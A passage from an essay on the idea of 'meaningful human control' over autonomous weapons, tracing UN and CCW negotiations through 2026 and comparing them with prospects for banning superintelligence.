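Her reasons for firing are to destroy enemy tanks and to spare civilians. Over a stretch of desert that contains only tanks, the weapon does what those reasons support, so it meets the tracking condition. Over a road near a village, it may detect the warm engine of a school bus and strike the bus, even though all her reasons count against it. The weapon is the same in both places, so whether it tracks her reasons depends on where and when she uses it. This is why Article 36 cared so much about limits on area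 and time. If the area is small and the weapon searches it only briefly, a commander can know what else is there.

Now suppose the weapon does hit a bus. If the commander knew that its sensors could mistake a bus for a tank, and she had decided that the road was clear, the result traces back to her. But perhaps the army had taught her only to enter coordinates, while the engineers who knew about the weakness didn't know where the army would fire the weapon. Then nobody had both the understanding and the responsibility, and the tracing condition fails. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made a similar connection in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), telling diplomats that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

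A weapon can meet one condition without the other. With better sensors, it might avoid hitting any bus even if no one in the army understood how the sensors worked, which would satisfy tracking but not tracing. A well-informed commander who fired the existing weapon into a busy town would be responsible for the deaths, which would satisfy tracing, but the weapon would still not respond to any reason to spare civilians.

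The two conditions improve on the bare phrase because they explain why the man at the fire button lacks meaningful control. He doesn't understand the system, and his button-pressing doesn't make it any more responsive to moral reasons. But the conditions don't settle the political argument, because some supporters of the phrase disagree once somebody defines it. Neither condition requires a person to consider each strike, so a weapon could meet both if it discriminated very well and its commanders understood it. Article 36 wants "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack", and would prohibit weapons that do not allow it.

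### What the UN talks have produced

The UN General Assembly has voted for action on autonomous weapons by large margins. It adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. The votes show that most governments want the talks to produce results, but the resolutions are not binding and did not require states to adopt meaningful human control.

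The detailed work has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That was close to what campaigners wanted, though "context-appropriate" had replaced "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes the experts still debating what the term meant in September 2025.

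The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the wording was "control and human judgment".

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| 2013 | Article 36 | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" |
| 2022 | British policy | "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| 2024 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
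| 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 2026 | Experts' final report | "control and human judgment" |

The British wording comes from the government's defence AI strategy. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the strategy for recognising a limit but criticised its lack of detail. The 2025 wording comes from the *Rolling Text* of the CCW GGE on LAWS.

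Several states thought the last change of word order mattered. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the final meetings, records Pakistan objecting that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway considered the new order a major concession. Israel preferred it because the old one could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain also supported the change, arguing that an armed force may need other kinds of control besides human control.

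The draft lost more safeguards on the last day, in a closed meeting held after UN cameras were off and outside observers had left. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation of the meeting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with their edits. Those edits removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review the targets an AI system has identified before a strike. The requirement for human review was about as close as the draft came to Article 36's original demand.

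Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how much remained. Austria told a later meeting that the result was well below its expectations but could still serve as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view.

The Convention's Review Conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms instead, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

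Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but the sequence of drafts is informative either way. A clear majority had earlier backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

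The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

So campaigners and the Red Cross still use the phrase, but the formula that states agreed on does not contain the word "meaningful". A weaker idea of human control did survive, and states disagree about what it requires:

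- *Whether it adds anything to existing law.* In a United Nations transcript from the experts' last day, Turkey put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. Israel likewise regards human control as a means of obeying the law rather than a rule in its own right. Pakistan wanted the measures for exercising control to be mandatory, so that states could not pick the ones that suited them.
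- *Whether a decision before launch is enough.* Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully. Norway replied that the proposal would not require constant direct control, but that people must sometimes reassess an attack as circumstances change, and must then be able to act on what they decide.
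- *Who decides what control means.* In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia called human control an important way of ensuring that weapons comply with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods.

### Vagueness or great-power opposition

After 13 years, the phrase has not produced a binding international rule. Great-power opposition explains this better than the phrase's vagueness does. In November, countries argued over "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions". These terms are fairly clear, and Russia rejected them because of what they meant. The requirement for people to review AI-selected targets was also clear, and the United States and Russia had it removed. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked even a perfectly defined version of human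 control. Turkey also said openly that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument.

The campaign against landmines, by comparison, made a precise demand, a ban on one type of weapon. When talks under the same Convention disappointed sympathetic governments, they negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outside it. More than 150 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China never have. A precise demand did not win over the great powers either, but it did let other states write a treaty without them. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same.

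Vagueness explains more of the text's weakness. Russia could praise human control while opposing any rule about it, just as a company can promise to keep humans in control while building superintelligence. The experts also spent much of their time on what the words meant. The delay favoured states that didn't want a treaty, because it is harder to persuade a government to give up a weapon it already has. In 2013 Article 36 wrote that no one had yet used a fully autonomous weapon. By September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

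A more specific demand in 2013 might have forced a decision before armies came to rely on these weapons. It might also have attracted far fewer states, and there is no way to find out. But the breadth of the phrase helped gather a large majority, as its defenders would expect, and most of that majority went on to support binding rules. The coalition in Geneva lost to states that had never joined it, but it mostly held together, which counts against the fear that a broad coalition will always fall apart when somebody proposes a specific measure.

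### How superintelligence differs

The weapons debate is an imperfect guide to superintelligence because the danger falls on different people. An autonomous weapon mainly endangers the enemy and nearby civilians, and it gives the army using it a military advantage, so the United States and Russia had selfish reasons to resist limits. A superintelligence that nobody could control would also endanger the country that built it, which is why Browne thinks governments could in principle agree to prohibit one.

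The other difference makes superintelligence harder to ban. A weapons treaty without the great powers could still do some good because it would restrain its members, and Article 36 hoped the stigma would discourage other states too. A ban on superintelligence has to cover every country able to build it. If 150 states signed but the United States and China did not, most of the world's leading AI developers could carry on as before.
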